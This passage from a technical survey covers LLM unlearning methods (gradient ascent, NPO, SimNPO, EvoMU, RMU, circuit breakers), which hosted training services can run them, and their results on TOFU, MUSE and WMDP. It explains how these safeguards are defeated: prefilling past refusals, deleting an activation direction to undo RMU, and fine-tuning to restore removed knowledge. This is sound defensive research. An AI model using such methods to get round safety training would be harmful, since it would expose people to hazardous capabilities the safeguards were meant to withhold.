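The traffic would be manageable. For a batch of eight 500-token texts in a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, each layer's activations take up 33 megabytes at two bytes per number. The full output distribution over Llama 3's vocabulary would be about 31 times as large. At 60 megabytes per second, sending one layer's activations would take about half a second in each direction.

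The commercial services don't give a custom loss access to the model's layers. According to Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, the custom-loss function has a setting for what the loss receives, and "logprobs" is the only value it accepts. Baseten has the same setting and restriction, and Fireworks AI also passes only logprobs. The same limit probably applies to Together's Tinker-compatible service. Renting a dedicated machine from Fireworks allows full-weight training but doesn't by itself give a loss access to the layers.

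The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service developed at Northeastern University, runs researchers' code where the model is hosted, so activations never have to leave the server. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Researchers write ordinary-looking code with a library called NNsight, which turns it into a graph of permitted operations, and the server executes that graph in the middle of the model's own computation. Restricting users to a known set of operations lets many of them share one copy of a model safely. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon let researchers run arbitrary code, so each of them needed a separate copy.

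The example code includes a LoRA adapter trained remotely on Llama 3.1 70B. The server creates the adapter's two thin matrices, runs the training loop and sends the matrices back. Another example trains a small linear map on Llama 3.1 405B to predict a layer's activations, with squared error as the loss. Combining the two would produce an adapter trained on an activation loss. But the LoRA example only trains the model to answer "Paris" to a blank prompt, and the paper's speed tests cover loading models and intervening on activations, not training.

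NDIF's *The Fabric* presents the service as one for inference, meaning running models rather than training them. It is free and open to research and educational users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. A group hoping to run representation rerouting there would first have to find out whether the current servers accept adapter training, and for how long.

Petals, a peer-to-peer network in which volunteers host different layers of a model, is closer to the interface sketched above because it sends activations to the user's machine and takes modified ones back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found it much slower than NDIF for modifying activations this way over a link of about 60 megabytes per second. Their comparison covered running a model, whereas training with a loss would also require sending gradients back.

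### Losses on weights, curvature and simulated attacks

Tinker has only an approximation of a penalty on the distance between the current weights and the starting ones, though this seems like the easiest loss to offer because the server holds both. Its optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, has an optional weight decay that shrinks LoRA's trained matrices A and B a little at each step, which pulls the model back towards the original.

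But the change to the model is B × A, and decay acts on A and B separately. If A and B are single numbers, B = 3 and A = 2 give a change of 6, and so do B = 6 and A = 1. A true distance penalty is 36 in both cases, but the sum of squares that decay reduces is 13 in the first and 37 in the second. Decay can also be too weak to notice. In Thinking Machines' example, the learning rate is 0.0001 and the decay is 0.01, so each step shrinks the entries of A and B by one part in a million, or 0.1% over a thousand steps.

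Other methods penalize each change to a weight according to how much it matters. For example, the penalty should be larger for weights that the model needs to answer general biology questions. Measuring this requires the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change, or an estimate built from many separate gradients. K-FADE, an unlearning method, relies on such curvature estimates. Tinker's documentation is inconsistent about whether users can read gradients. The *TrainingClient* reference lists them among the results of a training call, but Thinking Machines' description of the built-in losses lists only logprobs and the loss as outputs. Tinker has no documented call for sending altered gradients back. Baseten returns the overall size of the gradient after each update, which helps users spot a run that is going wrong but is far too little information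 to measure how much each weight matters.

Tamper-resistant training asks for the most, because its loss scores the model after a simulated attack. Let a(θ) be the attacker's loss for a single weight θ, and let the attacker take one step of size η:

θ′ = θ − η × a′(θ)

The defender wants a(θ′) to be high. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the starting weight is

a′(θ′) × (1 − η × a″(θ))

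where a″ is the curvature. With a(θ) = θ², θ = 1 and η = 0.1, the attacker moves to 0.8. The gradient there is 1.6 and the factor in brackets is 0.8, so the defender's exact gradient is 1.28. Each further attack step multiplies in another such factor.

A common shortcut drops the factor and uses 1.6. This avoids curvature, but it still applies a gradient computed at the attacked weights to the original ones. Tinker can save a model's state, run the attack and reload the saved state, which is most of what the shortcut requires. The gradient must also survive the reload, and Thinking Machines doesn't document whether it does. Evaluating tamper resistance is much easier because the attack is ordinary fine-tuning.

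| Loss family | Minimum access | Where a user can get it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy; forward KL estimated from the reference model's samples | Supervised fine-tuning, plus samples from the original model | Fixed-menu endpoints and programmable APIs |
| Gradient ascent with a cross-entropy retain term | Cross-entropy that accepts negative token weights | Programmable APIs |
| DPO, NPO and other smooth functions of chosen-token logprobs | Logprobs at every step, and a way to return coefficients | Tinker, Fireworks, Baseten; DPO also on some fixed menus |
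| Reverse KL estimated from samples | The same, plus samples from the model in training | Tinker, Fireworks, Baseten |
| KL over a few named tokens and a lumped remainder | Logprobs of several tokens per position | Tinker, Baseten |
| Exact KL over the vocabulary | Full output distributions of both models, or a built-in server loss | The researcher's own hardware |
| RMU, representation rerouting, LDIFS | Activations returned and their gradients accepted, or user code on the server | The researcher's own hardware; possibly NDIF |
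| Distance from the starting weights | A penalty on the weights inside the server's update | The researcher's own hardware; weight decay is a rough stand-in |
| Curvature-based methods such as K-FADE | Detailed gradient statistics and control of the update | The researcher's own hardware |
| Tamper-resistant training | Gradients taken at attacked weights and applied to the original ones; the exact form also needs curvature | The researcher's own hardware |

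## Experiments with unlearning losses on model outputs

Researchers outside the big labs can already run most unlearning losses that use only logprobs, because a programmable training API returns them. Most of these losses modify gradient ascent, a crude method, to fix its problems.

### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy of an answer, −log p. Gradient ascent on the forget set flips the sign:

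loss = log p(answer | question)

A logprob can't rise above 0 but can fall without limit, so the gradient ascent loss has no lower bound. Its gradient is also largest on text the model is already unlikely to produce, whereas the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards 0 as the model learns a token. In the earlier example, the cross-entropy gradient on the score of "all" is −0.56. With gradient ascent, it starts at +0.56 and reaches +0.99 when the probability is down to 0.01.

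The model uses the same weights for the forget texts and for its other abilities, so each unnecessary training step damages those abilities further. The loss also doesn't specify what the model should output instead. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The model's general ability quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish, which they called catastrophic collapse.

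### TOFU and its two scores

The experiments used TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, a benchmark from 2024. It contains 200 invented authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs written by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them from other training data. Researchers also train a second model on the remaining authors only. This retrained model is the target, because unlearning is supposed to produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forgotten authors.

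The first score, forget quality, measures how close the unlearned model comes to that target. For each question about a forgotten author, the scoring code divides the model's average likelihood for several wrong answers by its likelihood for a paraphrase of the right one. If the right answer has a per-token likelihood of 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.1, the ratio is 0.2. For a model that was never trained on text about the author, the ratio should be nearer 1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distributions of these ratios in the unlearned and retrained models, and the p-value is the forget quality. Researchers treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Forgetting too much also lowers the score, because a retrained model should not give the right answer a much lower likelihood than the wrong ones.

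The second score, model utility, covers what the model should keep. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The nine numbers are the probability of the right answer, the truth ratio and the word overlap with the right answer, each measured on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, averaged five runs of each method on the 5% task. Gradient ascent reduced utility from 0.62 in the original model to 0.00, with a forget quality of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Stopping early can help a little. On the 1% task, Zhang and colleagues saw forget quality peak at the sixth gradient step and then fall sharply, but they found no pattern that researchers could use to predict when to stop.

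### Gradient difference

The obvious repair is a retain term:

loss = log p(forget answer) − α × log p(retain answer)

Researchers call this gradient difference. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, the method brought utility back to 0.56, but forget quality stayed at about 0.000000004. The model also lost much of the knowledge it should have kept, as the probability it gave to right answers about the remaining authors fell from 0.99 to 0.49.

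The forget and retain terms have unequal effects. If the model gives a retain token a probability of 0.99, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that token's score is only −0.01, so the retain term does little until damage has occurred. The forget term's gradient stays at nearly full strength. The retain term also protects unrelated abilities only to the extent that they resemble the retain texts.

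### Negative preference optimization

NPO adds a floor. Zhang and colleagues started from DPO and treated each forget text as a worse answer with no better one beside it. With s for an answer's log-ratio to the reference model, log(p/q), DPO's loss is −log σ(β × [s(better) − s(worse)]). Dropping the better answer and multiplying by 2/β leaves

loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−βs) = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/q)^β)

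As p shrinks, the NPO loss falls toward 0 but never below it. Its derivative with respect to s is 2σ(βs), which is the weight NPO gives to the gradient on that text. Gradient ascent always uses a weight of 1. At the start of training p equals q, so s = 0 and NPO's weight is also 1. With β = 0.1, the weight is about 0.24 when s = −20 and 0.013 when s = −50. If β is close to zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

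If each step of gradient ascent lowers a text's logprob by 1, 50 steps lower it by 50, compared with about 22 for NPO. After 1,000 steps, the drops are 1,000 and about 53. Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this for logistic regression with nearly unrelated forget examples. The weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO. Language models are far more complicated, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest the same pattern.

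On TOFU's 5% task, only the NPO variants reached a forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% task, only NPO with a retain term did so while largely keeping the model's utility. When asked about a forgotten author, the model trained with this loss gave fluent wrong answers in the usual format, as a model that had never seen the author would. Models trained with gradient ascent tended to repeat words.

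The retain term also helped with forgetting. Forget quality improved as the researchers raised the term's weight from 0 to 2, then fell between 2 and 5. They suspect that the retain term preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes particular facts, a combination also found in the retrained model. Larger forget sets needed a higher retain weight. Forget quality exceeded 0.05 with a weight of 5 when the method forgot half of the authors, and with a weight of 12 when it forgot 90%. Utility was above 0.55 in both cases.

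### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues argue that NPO is wrong to measure progress relative to each answer's starting logprob. Suppose two forget answers have 20 tokens each. The model has memorized the first, which has a logprob of −2, and barely knows the second, which has a logprob of −40. Once both logprobs have fallen by 20, NPO gives both answers a weight of 0.24, although the memorized answer, now at −22, is still far more likely than the second was before unlearning.

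Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides by the answer's length L:

loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−(β/L) × log p)

SimNPO changes the weight to 2σ(β × average logprob per token)/L. With β = 3.5, the 2σ(·) factor is 0.83 for the memorized answer, which averages −0.1 per token, and 0.002 for the other, which averages −2. Almost all the weight therefore goes to answers the model has memorized. Dividing by the answer length L also stops long answers from dominating the early steps, when NPO still behaves like gradient ascent.

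On the 5% task, SimNPO raised forget quality from NPO's 0.79 to 0.99 and utility from 0.57 to 0.58. Forget quality is a p-value, and both scores mean that the test found no difference from the retrained model, so they are a weak basis for ranking the two losses. Splitting the forget set by answer length gives a better argument for SimNPO, since NPO scored 0.81 on the longer half and 0.58 on the shorter half. Fan and colleagues also tried both losses on a small GPT-2 model trained on artificial sequences whose length and memorization they controlled. When NPO was run until it forgot short sequences as well as a retrained model would, it did more damage to the sequences meant to be kept.

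SimNPO saves little money over NPO on a hosted service, because NPO needs reference logprobs only for the fixed forget set, and the researcher can store them.

### MUSE

TOFU has short answers about fictitious authors who are unrelated to the rest of the model's knowledge. MUSE, also from 2024, uses long texts. In its News half, the model must forget some BBC articles and keep others. In its Books half, it must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep the information in a fan wiki about the same characters, which is harder because the two overlap.

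MUSE measures how much forget text the model reproduces word for word, how many questions it can still answer about the forget texts, and how many it can answer about the retain texts. A fourth score, PrivLeak, comes from an attack that tries to distinguish forgotten texts from comparable texts the model was not trained on. The score is 0 when the attack works as well as it does on a retrained model. A strongly negative score means that the model still assigns the forgotten texts unusually high probability. A strongly positive score means that it assigns them unusually low probability, which also lets an attacker identify them.

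These are the News results that Fan and colleagues report for Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Word-for-word recall | Knowledge of forget texts | PrivLeak | Knowledge of retain texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 62.9 | −98.7 | 54.3 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0 | 53.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.3 | 108.1 | 28.2 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 108.9 | 37.6 |
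| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 72.9 | 39.7 |

None of the losses gets close to the retrained model's scores, which are the target. NPO nearly eliminates word-for-word recall but leaves most of the knowledge in place (56.9, down from 62.9). That may be enough for copyright, but it would be nearly useless for hazardous knowledge, since an attacker cares about the content and not the wording. NPO also removes nearly a third of the model's knowledge of the retain texts. On Books, NPO and SimNPO both removed all measured recall and knowledge of the novels, but knowledge of the wiki fell from 67.0 to 23.7 with NPO, 48.3 with SimNPO and 0.1 with gradient difference.

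### Tuning changes the ranking

Researchers often tune a new loss carefully but not the older ones they compare it with. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tuned eight methods on TOFU with 27 runs each and combined scores for forgetting, privacy and utility in a harmonic mean. SimNPO came first with 0.53, while the retrained model scored 0.58. RMU, which works on activations, came second with 0.52. NPO scored 0.15 and gradient difference 0.009.

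NPO ranks low only because of its privacy score. It scored 0.52 on forgetting and 0.99 on utility but 0.06 on privacy, and a single low score pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. The researchers had tuned the methods on forgetting and utility only, because tuning on privacy would require a retrained model, which nobody has in practice. They also found that other ways of ranking could reorder the methods considerably. So for readers who care about dangerous knowledge, and not about whether an attacker can work out what was in the training data, this table doesn't show that NPO is much worse than SimNPO.

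Dorna and colleagues also tested the scores themselves. They trained 30 models with the forget set's knowledge and 30 without it, then checked how well each score separated the two groups. TOFU's truth ratio did best, at 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while simple word overlap reached 0.79. Extraction strength, which measures how readily the model reproduces the memorized answer, reached 0.92 but held up best overall when they also compressed or retrained the models.

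More recent results look much worse for the older losses. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) reran gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO on four model families with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. On TOFU's 10% task, all three losses produced strong forgetting, but utility fell to between 0.00 and 0.21. On Llama 3.1 8B, NPO and SimNPO reached a forgetting score of 0.97 with a utility of 0.00. The researchers' own method, which freezes the model and trains small modules to damp selected activations, kept a utility of 0.53.

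However, Prenkaj and colleagues ran the older losses with default settings, and the settings seem to matter a great deal. In *EvoMU*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) tried 48 combinations of settings for SimNPO on the same task with Llama 3.2 1B. Utility stayed between 0.55 and 0.60 in all of them, compared with 0.60 for the original model, while forgetting ranged from slight to almost complete. This suggests that the collapse on Llama 3.1 8B came at least partly from the settings, though the evidence comes from a much smaller model.

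### EvoMU: a language model writes the losses

Batorski and Swoboda ran that grid to check their main result, on automating the design of unlearning losses. Their system, EvoMU, uses Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight model, to write loss functions as Python code. Each function receives the average logprob per token of each forget text and each retain text, under both the model in training and the reference model, and must return one differentiable number. It can't read activations or gradients, or generate text. A programmable training API provides everything such a function needs.

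The search starts with 10 losses. For each, the system trains a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the target model and computes a score that weights forgetting and utility equally. It then gives Qwen the code, training curves and results of the best five, and Qwen writes five variations on each. The system keeps the best three of those 25 and has Qwen write ten variations on each, for a total of 65 losses. A run takes 10 to 20 hours on two A100 GPUs.

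An outsider could afford this on a hosted service. If a TOFU question and its answer take about 100 tokens, seven passes over the 5% forget set and an equal number of retain texts take 280,000 tokens per loss, or 18 million for 65 losses. At twice Tinker's price for Qwen3-8B, to cover the extra forward pass, training would cost about $16. Evaluating the models would cost extra.

Qwen's proposals included losses with margins, squares, exponentials and logistic curves. Some made no sense because they rewarded the model for remembering the forget set, but none of these reached the final round. Others were equivalent to existing losses. For example, one of the first ten used min(z, 0), where z is the forget text's average logprob. A logprob is never positive, so min(z, 0) always equals z and the formula is gradient difference.

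The same is true of some of the winners. Write z_f and z_r for the average logprobs of the forget and retain texts, and Δ_f and Δ_r for how far each has moved from its value in the reference model:

| Benchmark | Winning loss | What it does in training |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 5% | 1.2 × Δ_f − Δ_r | Gradient difference with a forget weight of 1.2 |
| WMDP | 1.5 × Δ_f − Δ_r | Gradient difference with a forget weight of 1.5 |
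| MUSE News | 0.35 × min(z_f − z_r, 1) | Gradient difference that ignores any pair where z_f exceeds z_r by more than 1 |
| MUSE Books | 0.7 × z_f − z_r + 0.3 × max(−Δ_r, 0) | Gradient difference whose retain weight rises from 1 to 1.3 if the retain text becomes less likely than it was |
| TOFU, 10% | exp(Δ_f) − 0.6 × exp(Δ_r) | A forget push that fades, as in NPO, and a retain push that also fades if the retain text becomes less likely |

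(WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.)

In the first two losses, the reference logprobs are constants added to the loss, so they don't affect the gradient, as with the reference model in the faulty KL penalty described earlier. Batorski and Swoboda nevertheless describe the reference model as an anchor that keeps training stable. The cap in the MUSE News loss stops training on the pairs where the model remembers the forget text best, although the paper presents it as protection against extreme updates.

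Two of the winners are gradient difference, so their results show how much the settings matter. On WMDP's biology questions, the loss found by EvoMU cut accuracy from 73% to 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, and left the model with 53% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The paper's gradient difference baseline forgot slightly less and kept only 26% on MMLU. The two losses have the same formula apart from the weights, so the 27-point gap on MMLU must come from the weights, the number of steps and other training choices. That gap is larger than the one between NPO (51%) and SimNPO (44%) in the same table. According to the paper's appendix, the forget set was made up of WMDP's own questions, so a model could learn to miss those questions without losing the knowledge behind them.

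The search also had an odd target. Its score rewards the lowest possible probability and word overlap on the forget set, where TOFU asks for a match with the retrained model. The paper doesn't report TOFU's forget quality at all. Its results for the 10% task with Llama 3.2 1B show the consequence:

| Method | Word overlap with true answer | Per-token probability of true answer | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
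| Original model | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Retrained model | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Gradient difference | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| NPO | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO, closest of the 48 runs | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| EvoMU | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Supervised training on "I don't know" | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| DPO, preferring "I don't know" | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| DPO, preferring alternative answers | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

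A model that was never trained on the authors still shares 38% of its words with the true answers, because it repeats the question's phrasing and makes plausible guesses. EvoMU's model shares 4%, so its answers can't look like a normal model's. The SimNPO run in the table nearly matches the retrained model, but picking it from the 48 runs requires a retrained model for comparison. If the aim is to suppress dangerous knowledge, however bad the answers about it become, EvoMU's result may be preferable.

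EvoMU chose each loss using the same benchmark on which the paper reports its success. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, argue that researchers should judge automatically discovered algorithms on datasets kept out of the search, and found that such algorithms often do worse there. Batorski and Swoboda ran one such check, applying the loss for TOFU's 5% task unchanged to the other benchmarks. It did well on the 10% task and moderately on WMDP, where accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to 33% and MMLU accuracy stayed at 62%. It failed on MUSE News, where knowledge of the forget texts was 64.2, slightly more than the original model's, and PrivLeak was −99.8. The loss designed for MUSE News got PrivLeak to 4.4 and kept more knowledge of the retain texts than NPO or SimNPO (48.0), but it left 51.2 of the 62.9 points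 of knowledge it was supposed to remove.

Sampling losses from Qwen without refining them was enough to match the older methods on the 5% task, but Batorski and Swoboda report significantly better utility after the full search with its rounds of refinement. Five full runs with different random seeds had a mean utility of 0.63 (range 0.61 to 0.65), compared with 0.58 for SimNPO. EvoMU searched only a small part of what a logprob interface allows. Its functions receive one average per text, but an API like Tinker returns the logprob of every token. A loss could lower the probability of only the tokens that carry a secret, such as an invented author's birthplace, and leave the grammar around them alone.

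### What a fixed menu can imitate

A fine-tuning endpoint with a fixed set of losses can run gradient ascent and gradient difference exactly if it accepts negative token weights. Two of EvoMU's five losses would then also run unchanged. However, the customer loses control over when training stops. Gradient ascent performed best after six steps on TOFU's smallest task, so a service that trains for whole passes through the data and returns only the finished model may well train past the best point. A programmable API lets the researcher's code check the model after each step.

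NPO and SimNPO need more than fixed weights, because the weight on each text depends on how much the model has already forgotten it. A customer could approximate this by running several short jobs with negative weights closer and closer to zero. But within each job, texts that the model forgets quickly would get the same weight as texts it forgets slowly, which both losses are designed to avoid. If the endpoint doesn't return logprobs for the forget texts, the customer would also have to guess how fast to reduce the weights.

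If an endpoint doesn't accept negative weights, customers can instead train on refusals by pairing each forget question with "I don't know", which any supervised endpoint allows. In the table above, this reduced word overlap with the true answers to 0.02, but the true answers kept a per-token probability of 0.55, so the low overlap overstates how much the model forgot. The probability probably stayed high because a refusal competes with the true answer mostly at the first word. Training makes the model start with "I" instead of the author's name, but doesn't train it on what should follow if the name is already there. Someone who can supply the first few words of the answer may therefore get the rest, and supplying them is easy for an attacker who has the weights.

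DPO with "I don't know" as the better answer drove the probability of the true answer to about zero. In the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, it scored 0.14, almost the same as NPO's 0.15. Its weakness is that models refuse too often. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also replied "I don't know" to common-knowledge questions, and the method has the lowest utility in the table above.

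DPO with plausible but different answers as the preferred ones is probably the best substitute for a custom unlearning loss when only built-in losses are available. In the table, it comes about as close to the retrained model as NPO does. In the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, it scored 0.63 on forgetting and 0.95 on utility, but its privacy score was as poor as NPO's. A researcher could try it on Together's managed service without writing a loss.

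This approach requires someone to write the alternative answers. Training makes the model more likely to give them, so it learns specific falsehoods, whereas NPO would leave it to guess. This is harmless for questions about invented authors, but for a dangerous laboratory protocol, the writer would need to know enough to produce a convincing version that doesn't work. DPO's push against the true answer also weakens as the alternative becomes more likely, because it depends on the gap between the two. If the true answer's log-probability has fallen by 20 and the alternative's has risen by 10, the push with β = 0.1 is down to about 9% of its starting strength, compared with 24% for NPO.

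## Experiments with losses on internal representations

Output losses lower the probability of particular texts, but a model can reach a low loss while still computing the dangerous answer internally. Researchers write losses on activations to intervene earlier, in the layers where the model represents the hazardous material. Custom losses on hosted services can't use activations, so researchers run these experiments on their own hardware. Most of the experiments build on RMU, a loss meant to remove knowledge, or on representation rerouting, a loss meant to stop a model partway into a harmful answer.

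### The WMDP benchmark

Testing whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge requires questions that are safe to publish. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) spent over $200,000 writing 3,668 of them for *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Each question has four possible answers, and 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

The questions cover topics close to dangerous knowledge, such as laboratory methods for reconstructing viruses, but leave out the most sensitive details. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. The researchers withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish and used them as a private test.

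Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. A low score also doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. The scoring code picks whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, so a model with scrambled activations would score about 25%, as guessing would, whether or not it still holds the knowledge.

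### The RMU loss

Li and colleagues developed RMU alongside the benchmark. Its loss has two terms:

loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over forget tokens + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² over retain tokens

Here h is a token's activation at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and h₀ is the same token's activation in the frozen original model. The vector u is a random unit vector that stays fixed during training, and the number c sets the length of the target vector c·u. The first term is zero when every token of hazardous text has the activation c·u. The second is zero when every token of ordinary text has the same activation as in the original model.

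Suppose an activation has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token in a virology protocol has the activation (3, −1). Its squared distance from the target is 9 + 81 = 90, and the gradient is (−6, −18), so training raises both numbers. A token of ordinary text had the activation (2, 1) in the original model and now has (2.1, 0.8). The squared distance between these is only 0.05, but with α = 1,200 it adds 60 to the loss. Its gradient is (240, −480), far larger than the forget term's. Training therefore corrects small changes on ordinary text quickly, while the hazardous token's activation can move all the way to (6, 8), growing in length from 3.2 to 10.

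The loss uses activations from a single layer, fairly early in the model: layer 7 in Zephyr 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, and layer 15 in Yi 34B. Training updates only the feed-forward blocks in that layer and the two before it. The researchers believe these blocks hold most of the knowledge. Restricting the updates this way saves enough memory to make a 34-billion-parameter model manageable, and it leaves all later layers unchanged.

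The forget texts were GitHub passages about hacking and the biology papers that the WMDP questions were based on. The retain texts were Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology and programming texts to use as retain texts, but found that RMU worked better when the retain texts had little in common with the forget texts, since training on similar texts could restore the forgotten knowledge. They didn't train on the WMDP questions, so their test was harder than the one that EvoMU's losses passed.

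### What RMU removed

The scores below are percentages, except for MT-Bench, in which another model grades conversations on a ten-point scale.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr 7B after RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 7.10 |
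| Yi 34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 84.0 | 7.65 |
| Yi 34B after RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 22.3 | 46.0 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 8.30 |
| Mixtral 8x7B after RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 34.3 | 58.0 | 8.17 |

Accuracy on both hazardous subjects fell close to chance, and general ability fell by one or two points. Accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions, which the researchers left out of the unlearning, didn't change in Zephyr and fell by about three points in Yi. The models scored about the same on the private biology questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

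The three older methods that Li and colleagues tuned on Zephyr did much worse. SCRUB, the most effective of them on biology, left accuracy at 43.8% and cut the MT-Bench score to 1.43, so the model could barely hold a conversation.

RMU also damages knowledge in subjects close to the ones it targets. Zephyr and Yi dropped to chance on introductory virology, and Yi lost 38 points on computer security. MMLU has 57 subjects, so damage to two of them has little effect on its average. Zephyr's college biology score fell only from 68.1 to 63.2, so the loss doesn't destroy biology knowledge as a whole. Li and colleagues attribute the damage to the Wikipedia retain set, which provides no signal about where hazardous virology ends and textbook virology begins.

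### How RMU works inside the model

RMU began as a more elaborate method called CUT. Li and colleagues ran the model on prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism" and subtracted the expert activation from the novice one. They then pushed activations on hazardous text in the resulting direction, aiming to make the model process the text as a novice would. Further experiments showed that the effect came from making the activations longer and that the direction didn't matter. A random vector of the same length worked just as well.

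That finding suggests that RMU disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text rather than removing knowledge. In Yi 34B, the length of activations on hazardous text rose sharply after about 200 training steps, while on ordinary biology and programming text it stayed near its original value. The later layers, which were not trained, now receive very large vectors unlike any they have processed before. When the researchers searched for an adversarial prompt to make the unlearned Yi explain how to alter a flu virus, the model mostly repeated the word "more".

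In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), Arditi and Chughtai tested this account and found that RMU mostly adds "junk" to the model's activations on hazardous text. They removed the junk by deleting one direction from the activations, without changing any weights. The model became mostly coherent again on hazardous topics and recovered a significant proportion of its original knowledge. RMU therefore mainly hides knowledge behind noise, but it also keeps some knowledge inaccessible even when the noise is removed. Li and colleagues had trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the unlearned model's activations, and these did little better than chance. Arditi and Chughtai's result shows that a model can retain knowledge that such classifiers fail to detect.

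*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) reports that the unlearned model is highly sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept comes up in a prompt, the model's behaviour changes abruptly and the noise distorts the activations of all the following tokens, even if the rest of the prompt is harmless. This would explain the damage to introductory virology, because a textbook question about a virus uses many of the same words as a paper about enhancing one.

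Unlearning that can be undone by deleting a direction from the activations may still be useful to a company that serves a closed model, because its users can't edit the activations. It is much weaker protection for an open-weight model. Li and colleagues intended their method for closed models, and reported that fine-tuning an unlearned model on the forget texts restored its cybersecurity scores.

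### Representation rerouting

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to harmful answers in general. Several of them worked at Gray Swan AI, which sells AI security, and three had also worked on RMU.

They started from a weakness of refusal training, which teaches a model to begin its reply to a harmful request with something like "Sorry". The model can still write the harmful answer, so an attacker only has to get past the refusal, for example by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the answer ("Sure, here's how to...") and letting the model continue. Adversarial training shows the model known attacks and trains it to refuse them, but new attacks keep appearing.

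Zou and colleagues expected a loss on internal states to generalize better for two reasons. First, possible attacks are unlimited, but they all have to produce the same kinds of harmful text. If the model's internal state while it writes that text doesn't depend on how the attacker elicited it, a loss that disrupts the state blocks every attack. The training data then only has to cover harmful outputs, not the inputs that might lead to them. Second, a model writes an answer one token at a time, so an attack can be interrupted at any step.

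The argument holds only if the internal state is independent of the attack. This is an empirical question, and attackers have an incentive to look for a phrasing or a code that produces the same content through different activations.

The loss has a rerouting term for harmful texts and a retain term for ordinary ones:

rerouting term = max(0, cos(h, h₀))

retain term = ‖h − h₀‖

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The rerouting term therefore starts at 1 and pushes the activation on a harmful text away from its original direction until the two are at right angles. The term is cut off at zero, so it does not push the activation further.

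If training moves a harmful text's activation from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the cosine between the two is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so the loss term has barely fallen from its initial value of 1. If the activation moves to (8, −6), the cosine is 0 and so is the loss term. The activation is now twice its original length, but this doesn't affect the loss because the cosine doesn't depend on length. RMU pushes the activations of all hazardous tokens toward the same target, whereas rerouting lets them move to any direction perpendicular to the original one.

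The weights of the two terms change during training. At step t of T, the rerouting weight is α × (1 − t/2T) and the retain weight is α × t/2T. With α = 10, the value for Llama 3, the weights start at 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 at the midpoint and end at 5 and 5. Training thus disrupts the harmful states first and repairs ordinary behaviour afterwards. Starting with a retain weight of zero does little harm, because the model has not drifted yet. If, at the midpoint, the harmful text has a cosine of 0.96 and the ordinary text has drifted by (0.1, −0.2), a distance of 0.224, the loss is 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.224 = 7.76.

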